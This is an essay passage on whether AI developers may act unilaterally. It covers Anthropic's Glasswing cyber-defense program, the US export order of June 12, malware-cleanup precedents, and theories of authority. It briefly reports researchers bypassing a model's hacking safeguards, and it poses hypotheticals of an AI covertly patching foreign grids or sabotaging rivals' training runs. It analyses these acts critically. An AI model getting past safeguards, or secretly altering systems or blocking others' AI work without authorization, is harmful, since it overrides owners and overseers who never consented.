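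Protecting the most people first is a reasonable rule, but it favors big suppliers and big countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on its national grid would fall short of that figure even if it cut off every household. Kenyans benefit indirectly, because a repair to Windows or Linux reaches users everywhere, but software that only Kenyans use has to wait. Anthropic said it meant to extend the program to many more countries, and that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools.

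The reported results all come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the program because partners pay for the model once their free credits run out. It says the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have repaired both. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing them is now the slow part.

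Even in these months, the decision was not entirely Anthropic's. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the White House was seeking wider access to the model in mid-April. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that later that month it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. Five weeks later, Anthropic admitted twice as many as it had planned to add, after what it called close collaboration with the US government and others. It is unclear whether officials had changed their minds, or why.

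### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night.

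The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including competitors' models, could do the same things. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts, because Anthropic has published its version but says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

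The legal basis is also disputed. In a June 18 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, four members of the House, two from each party, said they believed his department had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export license (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). The regulation they cite, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), concerns the risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use a product. They also asked whether the department was relying on its power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and, if so, whether it had completed the consultation between agencies and the public notice that the act requires.

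Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, testified at a hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). So the State Department, which manages relations with allies, did not have to approve the order, even though it applied to the citizens of every ally. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

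Another difficulty is that the models never left the United States. A user in Berlin sends a question to an American server and gets an answer back, so the government had to treat access to the model as an export. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, thinks it is debatable whether existing law supports that. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) also worries about the alternative, in which companies control access to strategically important technology but have commercial incentives that diverge from the public's aims.

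### How access came back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. S&P Global still described the reversal as partial in mid-July, but Anthropic and Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks government measures affecting technology, both report that the department ended the whole order on June 30.

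Even so, Anthropic did not regain the freedom it had in April. When it announced the end of the controls, only a set of American organizations had Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its remaining partners at home and abroad. According to a July 1 update, access to both models is restored, but the update does not specify whether that includes the foreign partners. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

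An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary process in which companies show the government new models before release. Kessler told the hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of it. Other developers will find the process hard to refuse after watching a competitor's main product disappear in one evening.

Parts of the government also lost access, including parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). The department and Anthropic had quarreled over the company's refusal to let the military use its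 software unconditionally, and that dispute may have contributed as much to the NSA's loss of access as concern about foreigners did. FedScoop (2026) reported that the legal dispute was still going on in September, while Anthropic was expanding what it offered other parts of the government.

Anthropic is again deciding who gets access to Mythos. It released the latest version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 to vetted partners only. On October 6 it opened three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and it is moving the Glasswing partners into one of them.

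### The allies' complaints

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the controls ended. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European governments had been asking for Mythos since April, but that at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could test it. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* adds that these governments feared Washington could take access away again if its priorities changed. Both accounts draw heavily on the same Politico article, so they only partly corroborate each other. Axios separately reports that the shutdown had set back allies' cyberdefenses.

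The complaints were mostly informal. The official agenda had an item on emerging and disruptive technologies, but Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă* reports that experts expected the real discussion to take place outside the formal sessions. A White House official replied that the administration was working with allies on their collective security without holding back innovation, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic e l'AI al centro del vertice NATO* (2026). None of these accounts describes the United States consulting its allies before June 12, and the order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. An ally that disagreed could only complain afterward or build its own AI, as some Europeans now want to do.

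### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI has limited its strongest hacking tools in much the same way. DW reports that the government asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The government's GPT-5.6 request, made before the model's general release, disrupted users less than the June order but gave outsiders even less to examine.

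### How the four views would judge it

Glasswing partners asked for the model and used it mainly on software they were responsible for. Neither Anthropic's choices nor the government's order altered anyone's computers against their will. The case is therefore good evidence about who gets to share or withhold a protective tool, but little evidence about how people would respond to a company that repaired their machines without asking.

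Someone who thinks a single developer may act would approve of Anthropic's decision to start without waiting for a mandate. But Glasswing was far from a pivotal act. It stopped no other project, and in June Anthropic expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The US government's order also fits poorly with this view's assumption that governments move too slowly, since it came three days after a launch and Anthropic obeyed within hours. A developer in the same position that planned a pivotal act would have to hide it from its own government or finish before receiving such an order. Still, switching off one American company's product is far easier than stopping dangerous projects around the world.

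Supporters of a democratic coalition would welcome the head start. Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The coalition's supporters would object to the June order because its ban depended on whether a person was American, so it covered an Estonian defending a NATO network as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. A coalition with agreed rules would have exempted its members. But the United States would be its strongest member, and Glasswing's foreign partners had no rule they could use to hold the United States to such an agreement.

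The view that defensive tools need no mandate easily supports the repairs, because maintainers accepted them freely and they protect people who have never heard of Glasswing. The model is harder to defend on these grounds because it can also write attacks. Until the repairs arrive, those with access to it know about weaknesses in software that everyone else depends on. Buterin, who distrusts small groups with opaque power, would probably dislike both Anthropic's and Lutnick's lists of who could use the model. His own emergency brake would at least stop everyone's machines equally, which the June order did only by accident.

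People who think only an international body should make such decisions would say that neither Anthropic nor the US government had the authority to decide for the rest of the world. Anthropic did somewhat better than the government by Buchanan and Keohane's test, under which institutions should explain themselves and let others challenge them. It published its criteria and promised a public report within 90 days, whereas members of Congress had to write to Lutnick to ask what his criteria were. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing. It did not say who would appoint those members, or whether countries with no Glasswing partners would have a seat.

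## Where defense ends and imposition on others begins

If Anthropic had used Claude Mythos to repair strangers' computers uninvited, it would have been imposing the repairs on their owners, however useful they were. Five questions help to show how far a deployment goes beyond defense:

- Did the owner of the affected system consent?
- Where do the effects fall, and does the deploying group have any authority over the people there?
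- Does the group use force or threaten to?
- Can the people affected undo what it did?
- Does it take away other people's power to defend themselves?

Most of these questions are fairly easy to answer when somebody enters a hospital's server at night. The question about self-defense is harder, because an act can disarm people without touching anything they own.

### How a shield can disarm others

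A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasts this with the position of countries in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a country does to make itself safer make other countries less safe, which he calls the security dilemma. Britain once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whether or not the British meant to use it that way.

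Even fixed fortifications can have this effect. Jervis cites Churchill's report of a 1936 remark by the German foreign minister about the forts being built on Germany's western border. The minister expected the countries of Central Europe to feel very differently about their foreign policies once they saw that France could not enter Germany. By keeping the French out, the forts would leave Germany freer to threaten countries that France might otherwise have helped.

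Missile defense shows the problem most clearly. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 950 of the other's. The victim could still fire back 50, enough to destroy 50 cities, so neither country attacks. Now one of them builds a shield that can shoot down 50 warheads. The shield would hardly help if the other country struck first, because 950 warheads would get through. But if the shield's owner struck first, it could stop all 50 warheads fired in return. The shield would therefore take away the other country's only real protection, its ability to punish an attacker.

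For this reason Jervis classes city defenses as mainly offensive, and he has similar worries about weapons that hunt missile submarines. Defenses around missile silos are different, because they help a country keep its ability to retaliate.

The United States and the Soviet Union applied this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each promised not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have up to 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 around a field of missile silos, until a 1974 protocol limited each country to one site. In 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had argued that missile defenses could provoke an arms race or even a first strike, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

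In 1983, US President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against missiles. In his speech, reproduced in the Center for History and New Media's *President Reagan Proposes a Missile Defense System*, he admitted that people could see defenses paired with offensive weapons as "fostering an aggressive policy", but said that the United States sought no military superiority. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". Reagan may have been entirely sincere, but a working shield would have outlasted his presidency, and Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors.

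Supporters of missile defense think such fears were exaggerated. Dodge (2023) notes in *Commemorating the Fortieth Anniversary of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative Speech* that Reagan suggested sharing the technology with the Soviet Union. The Soviets signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles before Reagan left office, although critics had predicted disaster for arms control. This is fair evidence that announcing a shield need not start an arms race, but weaker evidence about the effects of a working shield, because the United States had spent more than $60 billion on the program by the end of the century and never got an operable system.

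The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that this gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up work on weapons that evade defenses. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several such weapons as a direct response to the withdrawal, though he might have wanted them anyway. The article predicts a similar reaction to Golden Dome, the shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the Pentagon designed the first stage to deter an attack on American leaders or a limited strike by a rogue state. That would leave Russia well able to retaliate. But Trump's order calls for protection against every kind of missile attack, and other governments will plan for that possibility too, even if the finished shield is more limited.

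AI could create the same difficulty in computer networks. If one country's AI repaired every flaw in its own systems while other countries' systems stayed vulnerable, that country could attack the others with little fear of retaliation. The defense-first programs of Drexler and Buterin avoid this only if other countries get similar protection at about the same time. Jervis thinks the dilemma almost disappears when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defense is at least as strong as offense. A program that finds software flaws is useful for both attack and defense, so a rival cannot infer its owner's intentions from the program itself. The rival has to consider what the program newly allows its owner to do.

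### Cleaning other people's computers

Publishing a patch imposes very little, because each owner decides whether to install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is. Early in 2021, hackers were breaking into servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email program. The Justice Department (2021) says that other groups followed in March, after news of the flaws and the patch came out. Owners who were slow to install the patch then faced more attackers, and Microsoft could not undo the disclosure. But the patch gave owners a way to protect themselves, and withholding it would have left them open to the original hackers.

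Some of the intruders left behind web shells, small pieces of code that let them come back. Many owners removed them, but at the end of March hundreds remained on American servers. In April, with a court's permission, the FBI copied one group's remaining web shells and sent a command through each one that made the server delete it. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malicious code. SearchSecurity's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI acted without telling the owners or getting their consent. Afterward it tried to reach them by email, directly or through their internet providers.

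The FBI took similar action against PlugX, a program that hackers paid by the Chinese government had used to steal information from computers. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled the infected machines, and French police had taken it over by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX came with a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect a computer's legitimate functions. The Justice Department says the FBI then removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine warrants, the last of which expired in January 2025.

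The FBI did not warn these owners either, because the hackers might have adjusted in response, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. That is a good reason for secrecy, but almost anyone who enters a computer secretly could give it. The FBI differs because it had to persuade a judge first, and the owners live under the courts that gave permission. The warrants also covered only computers in the United States.

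The takedown of Emotet in January 2021 reached much further. Emotet spread through email and let criminals install other malware on infected computers. It appeared to have infected about 1.6 million computers worldwide since April 2020, only about 45,000 of them in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police outside the United States replaced Emotet on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, which infected computers anywhere would download at their next automatic update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but left any other malware in place.

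On April 25 the German police had the remaining copies of Emotet uninstall themselves. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that before then, more than 50,000 infected systems had been contacting a police server that collected evidence. According to the American account, the operation did not extend to the owners' own information. The malware contacted the police server for instructions, so the police did not break into these machines in the usual sense. But a laptop in Lima could have run German police code for three months without the consent of its owner or any Peruvian court. Whether that violates a country's sovereignty is a separate legal question.

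American officials seem to have recognized the difficulty, since their affidavit specifies that foreign agents, not the FBI, replaced the malware. The FBI was less cautious in a later operation. It used its own servers to make computers "in the United States and elsewhere" download a program that removed malware called Qakbot, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, most of them abroad.

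Whoever released the Welchia worm in August 2003 did so without the backing of a court or police force, apparently to stop another worm, Blaster, that was spreading through a flaw in Windows. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) describes how Welchia entered a computer, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its search for more computers to enter also flooded company networks with traffic.

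The US Navy was already testing the patch before installing it widely. Welchia arrived first and brought web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs' network could not handle the load either, though an official there partly blamed his own department for installing patches too slowly. Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, according to Smarter MSP. Naraine reported that in September the worm temporarily crippled the State Department's system for screening visa applicants.

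Welchia's author had set it to delete itself on January 1, 2004, too late to prevent the disruption to the Navy in August. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should put an end to the idea of "defensive worms". That experience is a strong argument against worms that spread without anyone controlling them. A less aggressive worm might have avoided the disruption, but it would still have overridden the Navy's decision to test the patch first.

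### Whether an owner could reasonably object

Some people would call an unrequested repair a kindness that nobody can reasonably refuse. If a neighbor's house is flooding while she is away, someone should go in and turn off the water. Likewise, the owners of infected computers usually do not know about the infection, and hardly any of them would want to keep a Chinese spy program. Criminals may also be using their machines to attack other people.

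This is persuasive when the rescuer only deletes malicious code, though even then an owner might want to study the code or keep the evidence. It is less persuasive for patches, which change software the owner relies on. The Navy had a sensible reason to wait that Welchia's author could not have known. A neighbor can see the water coming under the door, but someone who repairs a million computers at once knows almost nothing about most of their owners.

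The opposite view is that any entry without consent is a violation, because owners have the right to decide who uses their computers. An owner who finds that a stranger has been inside also can't easily tell a repair from an attack, and has to pay for the same investigation either way. But most people accept that a court may sometimes authorize the police to search a house against the owner's wishes. If that is right, consent cannot be the only thing that makes an entry permissible. An emergency might sometimes excuse an entry too, under the plea of necessity.

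This view is also too lenient, because under it only entry into others' territory or computers counts as imposition. A missile shield involves no such entry, yet it could do far more harm to outsiders than deleting a web shell.

### Two cases with more powerful AI

Imagine that an American company's AI finds a flaw in software that runs electric grids in thirty countries and repairs it everywhere one night without anyone's consent. The company and the grid operators answer to no common authority. The company threatens no one, and it saves the old software so that the operators can go back to it. But restarting a grid's software, unlike restarting an office computer, could black out a city, and going back to the old software would not undo the harm to patients in a hospital that lost power.

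If the company closes the route it used for the repair and gives the operators a full record of the changes, the operators will be better protected against everyone, including the company. If it keeps a way back in for future repairs, it can also use that access to switch off the grids, so thirty countries would depend on its goodwill.

In the other case, a coalition's AI secretly corrupts every large AI training run outside the coalition, so that the finished models are useless. No one gets hurt, but the coalition is using force against the laboratories' work, just as if it had wrecked their machines. It can stop at any time, but the laboratories cannot recover the months they lost. If countries come to need advanced AI to defend themselves, the sabotage also leaves the blocked countries in much the same position as a country whose missiles can no longer get through. The coalition may want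 only to prevent a catastrophe, but the blocked countries cannot be sure of that, and the coalition's next leaders may want something else.

If the coalition also stopped its own large training runs and let outsiders verify this, other countries would be less at its mercy, though the halt would still be an imposition on them. Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly gave up nationwide missile defenses so that neither had to fear the other's.

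| Case | Did owners consent? | Where do the effects fall? | Force or threat? | Can those affected undo it? | Does it weaken others' defenses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a patch | Yes, if they install it | Everyone who uses the software | No | The patch, but not the disclosure | No, though slow owners face more attackers |
| FBI and web shells, 2021 | No, but a court approved | United States | No | Little to undo | No |
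| FBI and PlugX, to 2025 | No, but courts approved | United States | No | Little to undo | No |
| Emotet takedown, 2021 | No | Many countries | No | Little to undo | No |
| Welchia, 2003 | No | Many networks, without limit | No threat, but it broke in | The patch, but not the disruption | Briefly, by hindering the cleanup |
| National missile shield | It enters nobody's property | Rival countries | Not by itself | Only by building more or different weapons | Yes, if it can stop retaliation |
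| AI repairs foreign grids | No | Abroad | No threat, but it breaks in | The software, but not a blackout | Only if the company keeps access |
| AI blocks foreign training | No | Abroad | Yes | Not the lost time | Yes |

These answers settle the cases at either end. Nobody needs outsiders' permission to publish a patch, and blocking foreign training is an imposition on every count. In the cases between, different questions can support different courses of action. If the police had acted only on computers in their own countries, they would have respected other countries' authority but left most of Emotet's victims connected to the criminals. Thirty allies might consent to share a missile shield, but their agreement would make the shield more alarming to everyone outside it. A block on AI training that the coalition can lift at will is easier to undo than a wrecked data center, but it also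 gives the coalition continuing power over the blocked country.

When the answers to these questions conflict, the loss of self-defense should usually count most, because people who can still defend themselves can contest anything else done to them. A grid operator that did not want the repair can remove it, lock the company out and demand compensation, but a country that has lost its means of defense can do little more than ask for them back.

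## Whether a good outcome can replace authorization

If a company ruined a foreign laboratory's chips and thereby saved everyone on earth, the laboratory's government could still ask what gave the company the right to decide, and whether the government must accept the company's next decision too, even if it might seem petty to complain about not being asked first. Some philosophers think authority comes from serving people well, so on their view good results do much to establish it. Others think results can show that an act was worth doing but cannot give anyone the right to do it.

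### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that subjecting one person's will to another's is justified only if the authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* explains two of his conditions. Under the normal justification thesis, people must act better on their own reasons by following the authority than by not doing so. Under the independence condition, acting well on those reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. A government that tells everyone to drive on the right easily meets both conditions. A brilliant matchmaker who ordered people to marry would fail the second, because most people have good reason to choose a spouse themselves, even if the matchmaker would choose better.

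Preventing extinction seems to meet both conditions. Almost everyone has reason to stay alive, and hardly anyone would rather die than take orders. If engineers in Lagos are about to train an AI that would kill everybody, and only a developer in California knows it, the engineers would do better to obey the developer's order to stop.

This gives the developer authority only on questions where its judgment is better, so knowing which training runs are dangerous would not entitle it to direct Nigeria's whole AI industry. The authority is also limited to giving orders that people can follow. An AI that secretly ruins the engineers' chips gives them no order, so its makers would need a separate argument for using force.

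The engineers also need a way to know whom to obey. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts have authority only if a policy of obeying them does not cause much the same problems that the experts are supposed to correct. Engineers who cannot tell whether their AI is dangerous probably cannot tell which of two disagreeing developers is right about it. Fabienne Peter adds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often involve complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. No developer has a record of correctly predicting which AI would have ended the world, whereas a surgeon can point to hundreds of earlier operations.

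*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Suppose a panel of economists would set better taxes than parliament does. Citizens might do better by obeying the panel, but most people would still say that parliament has the right to set taxes.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from government by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from government for the people. A government gains output legitimacy by solving problems that its people share and cannot solve separately. Scharpf was writing about the European Union. Its citizens have a weaker common identity than the French or the Danes do, so they have less reason to accept being outvoted by one another. He thought common interests could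 still support common institutions, though for a narrower range of tasks.

Output legitimacy fits a stabilizing deployment in one respect, because everyone shares an interest in not being killed by AI, even though humanity has an even weaker common identity than Europe. But Scharpf was describing lasting institutions, where elections, independent experts and bargaining between governments keep officials from abusing their power. A company that acts once in secret has none of these safeguards. The shared interest also supports the goal more than the means. Everyone gains if a deadly AI is never built, but a company that prevents it by destroying every advanced chip except its own gains far more than everyone else.

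### Why being right is not enough

A state can be justified and still lack legitimacy. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, explains that justification concerns a kind of state, while legitimacy depends on a particular state's actual history with the people it rules. On the view Simmons takes from John Locke, that history must include their free and informed consent. Discussing a similar view held by Robert Nozick, Simmons notes that if outsiders imposed a state by force, it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects, even if it were an acceptable kind of state.

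The same reasoning applies to AI. A world agency with good procedures might be justified in disabling the laboratory in Lagos, but a company that did the same thing with the same care would not thereby acquire the agency's right to do it. Simmons also thinks a state can be legitimate toward some of its subjects and not others. A deployment might likewise be legitimate toward Estonians who had agreed to it but not toward Kenyans who had not, even if it protected both equally well.

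A developer could fairly reply that hardly any government meets this standard, since most people never consented to the state they live in. But that only puts the developer in the same position as those governments. A government without full consent may be justified in arresting a murderer, and the developer may likewise be justified in a particular act, but that wouldn't oblige anyone to obey the developer.

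Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, does not require actual consent. He accepts that some people know better than others which political decisions are good, but calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that they should rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), his contribution to an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he says the inference needs a further premise connecting expertise to authority.

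Estlund assumes that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He excludes crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. But a qualified point of view can be wrong. Estlund thinks that even if the pope really did know God's will, a state would have no right to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

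This test depends heavily on who counts as qualified, and Estlund deliberately leaves much of that open. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan objects that the test comes very close to a circular defense of democracy. He also thinks "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". According to Estlund's *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), the philosopher David Copp calls one of the test's main features a "stipulation".

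The vagueness would be dangerous if a developer applied the test to itself. If the developer could dismiss everyone who doubted the danger of AI as unqualified, it could pass whenever it liked. Estlund's example of the atheists suggests that the developer is not entitled to do this. An informed person who thinks a laboratory's AI is harmless may be badly mistaken, but she is not crazy or vicious.

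### The aim and the means

The aim of preventing extinction easily passes Estlund's test. He lists six "primary bads", including war, famine and genocide, that he assumes anyone with a reasonable view would consider very important to avoid. The death of everyone surely belongs with them. A few people might welcome it, but wanting the rest of humanity killed is clearly a vicious view.

People who agree on the aim may still disagree about the means. Before ruining the chips in Lagos, the company would have to justify at least three more claims: that the AI there would otherwise kill everyone, that no milder measure would stop it, and that this company should be the one to act. Qualified people could reject any of them. Estlund calls the third kind of claim an invidious comparison, because it puts some people in charge of others on the ground that they know better. He thinks some qualified people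 will always reject such comparisons, at least when they rest on expected rather than past performance.

An asteroid heading for the earth would be an easier case. Astronomers everywhere could calculate its path, so almost no one could reasonably deny the danger. But if a space agency tried to deflect it and the push fell short, the point of impact might move from one country to another. People in the second country could reasonably object to that plan, even though they could not reasonably object to its goal of saving humanity.

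Estlund also rules out some means whatever they achieve. He says a government may not execute hungry people to avert a famine. Presumably, a company also may not cut off a hospital's power to stop an AI. But he acknowledges that his test may have to give way. If acting only on reasons that everyone qualified could accept would lead to a terrible enough result, there might be "more to be said for, say, saving the human race." A developer that really was about to save humanity would then have a very good reason to act without permission, but a developer that was wrong about the danger would think it had the same reason.

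Estlund's idea of normative consent may help the developer more. He holds that people can come under an authority they never accepted if it would have been morally wrong to refuse it if asked. His example is an imaginary country without courts, where people would be wrong to refuse a fair system of juries. The developer could similarly argue that people would be wrong to refuse protection from extinction.

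They would probably be wrong to refuse a fair system for stopping deadly AI projects. But that does not oblige them to accept the company's authority, just as someone who ought to accept jury verdicts need not accept the verdict of a neighbor who owns a jail. The company could answer that no fair system exists and that there is no time to create one. This is a serious answer, but it would give the company authority only if the company could show every qualified person that it was the best substitute available, which brings back the invidious comparison.

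### Kosovo in 1999

On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking the Albanian majority in Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorized the bombing, and Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution to authorize it. On March 26, the Council voted on a draft resolution from Russia, Belarus and India demanding that the bombing stop. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against.

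NATO's supporters could fairly take some encouragement from the vote, since seven of the twelve were not NATO members, including Malaysia, Brazil and Bahrain. Still, refusing to stop something is different from authorizing it. The United States, Britain and France could each have vetoed the draft even if everyone else had supported it. If an act counted as authorized whenever the Council failed to stop it, every permanent member could authorize its own wars by vetoing any resolution against them.

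An independent commission, set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister, reported in 2000 that the intervention in Kosovo had been illegal but legitimate. It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it beforehand. The commission thought it was legitimate because no diplomatic options remained and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

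The commission did not want this to become a general license, so it proposed conditions for future interventions. Interveners should act only in response to severe violations of human rights, aim mainly to protect the victims, and use a method reasonably likely to end the suffering quickly. They should first make a serious attempt at a peaceful solution, and they should act collectively. They should also obey the laws of war even more strictly than usual and not have been condemned by the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. A permanent member of the Council can avoid condemnation there by vetoing the resolution.

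The commission's use of "legitimate" is closer to what Simmons calls "justified". It found good reasons for the bombing, but those reasons do not show that NATO had a right to decide for everyone the bombing endangered. Many Kosovo Albanians wanted NATO's help, and Raz's account supports action on their behalf fairly well. People in Belgrade had no such relationship with NATO, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the bombing. By Estlund's test, the aim of stopping mass expulsions and killings is hard to reject, but the use of bombing to achieve it is easier to reject. India, a democracy with little stake in Kosovo, did reject it.

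The verdict was influential. The preface to Martin Ortega's study of European intervention describes an emerging system of values, at least in Europe, in which an intervention "may be illegal yet legitimate". *Law, Force, and Human Rights* describes a widening gap between what international law allows and what morality requires. But it also explains that people rely on law in these cases because it can make the consequences of an act predictable and keep power from being arbitrary.

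A developer would have difficulty using Kosovo as a precedent. The refugees were shown on television, and the violence had gone on for a year before NATO acted. A developer that stops an AI before anyone finishes building it can point only to a forecast, so it would fail the commission's first condition as written. It might argue that extinction is so much worse than anything in Kosovo that nobody should wait to see victims, but the commission did not make that argument for preventive action.

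### Approval after the fact

In August 1990, a group of West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war without asking the Security Council. In January 1991, the Council's president issued a statement commending their efforts. In November 1992, the Council commended them again in Resolution 788, which also imposed an arms embargo on Liberia. The next year it sent observers to work alongside the troops. Many lawyers treat this as approval after the fact, though others doubt that commending the force amounted to authorizing it.

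The approval meant something partly because the Council could have withheld it. The troops were still in Liberia, and the Council could have demanded that they leave or refused to help them. The Council also hadn't sent the troops itself, so it was not simply approving its own decision. But it could not speak very directly for Liberians, many of whom lived in territory held by rebels fighting the West African force.

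Strictly, nobody can authorize what has already happened. If someone sells a neighbor's bicycle while she is away, she can forgive the sale by accepting the money when she returns, and the buyer can keep the bicycle, but the seller still had no right to sell it. Approval after the fact can likewise forgive a deployment and let its results stand, and it can authorize what the deploying group does next. In Kosovo, the Security Council authorized later action without approving what came before. Resolution 1244, of June 1999, authorized an international force to keep the peace there but did not endorse the earlier bombing.

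Relying on later approval also encourages people to act first. This is one reason Buchanan and Keohane would require a hearing before a preventive attack as well as a review after it.

#### When nothing happens

A successful deployment may leave no sign that it was needed. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the laboratory's AI would have killed everyone. The company ruins the chips, and a year later everyone is alive. They would be alive whether the AI was deadly or harmless, so their survival is not evidence either way about whether the company was right, and the scientist should still think the chance was 10 percent.

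The Y2K problem is a similar case. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have misread the year 2000, few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how many of the repairs were necessary. They can at least compare countries that spent heavily on repairs with countries that did little, whereas a worldwide AI deployment would leave no unprotected country for comparison.

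Reviewers would therefore need evidence about the AI itself, such as a sealed copy of the half-trained model and the records of its training. They could then judge the company by what it had reason to believe when it acted. That is a fair standard for deciding whether to punish the company, but meeting it would not show that the deployment saved anyone.

#### When the act changes the judges

The deployment may also have changed the people who later approve of it. A company with the only advanced AI could control much of what the public learned about the deployment, and could use the AI to persuade people that deploying it had been necessary. Approval won by propaganda would give the company no authority. People who depended on the company for protection might also be afraid to withhold approval.

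People can sincerely approve of an act afterward without having authorized it. A child whom kidnappers raise kindly may grow up loving them and sincerely say that she is glad they took her, but they still had no permission to take her. Similarly, people who grow up after a deployment may prefer the world it made because it is the only one they know, and anyone the deployment killed will have no say.

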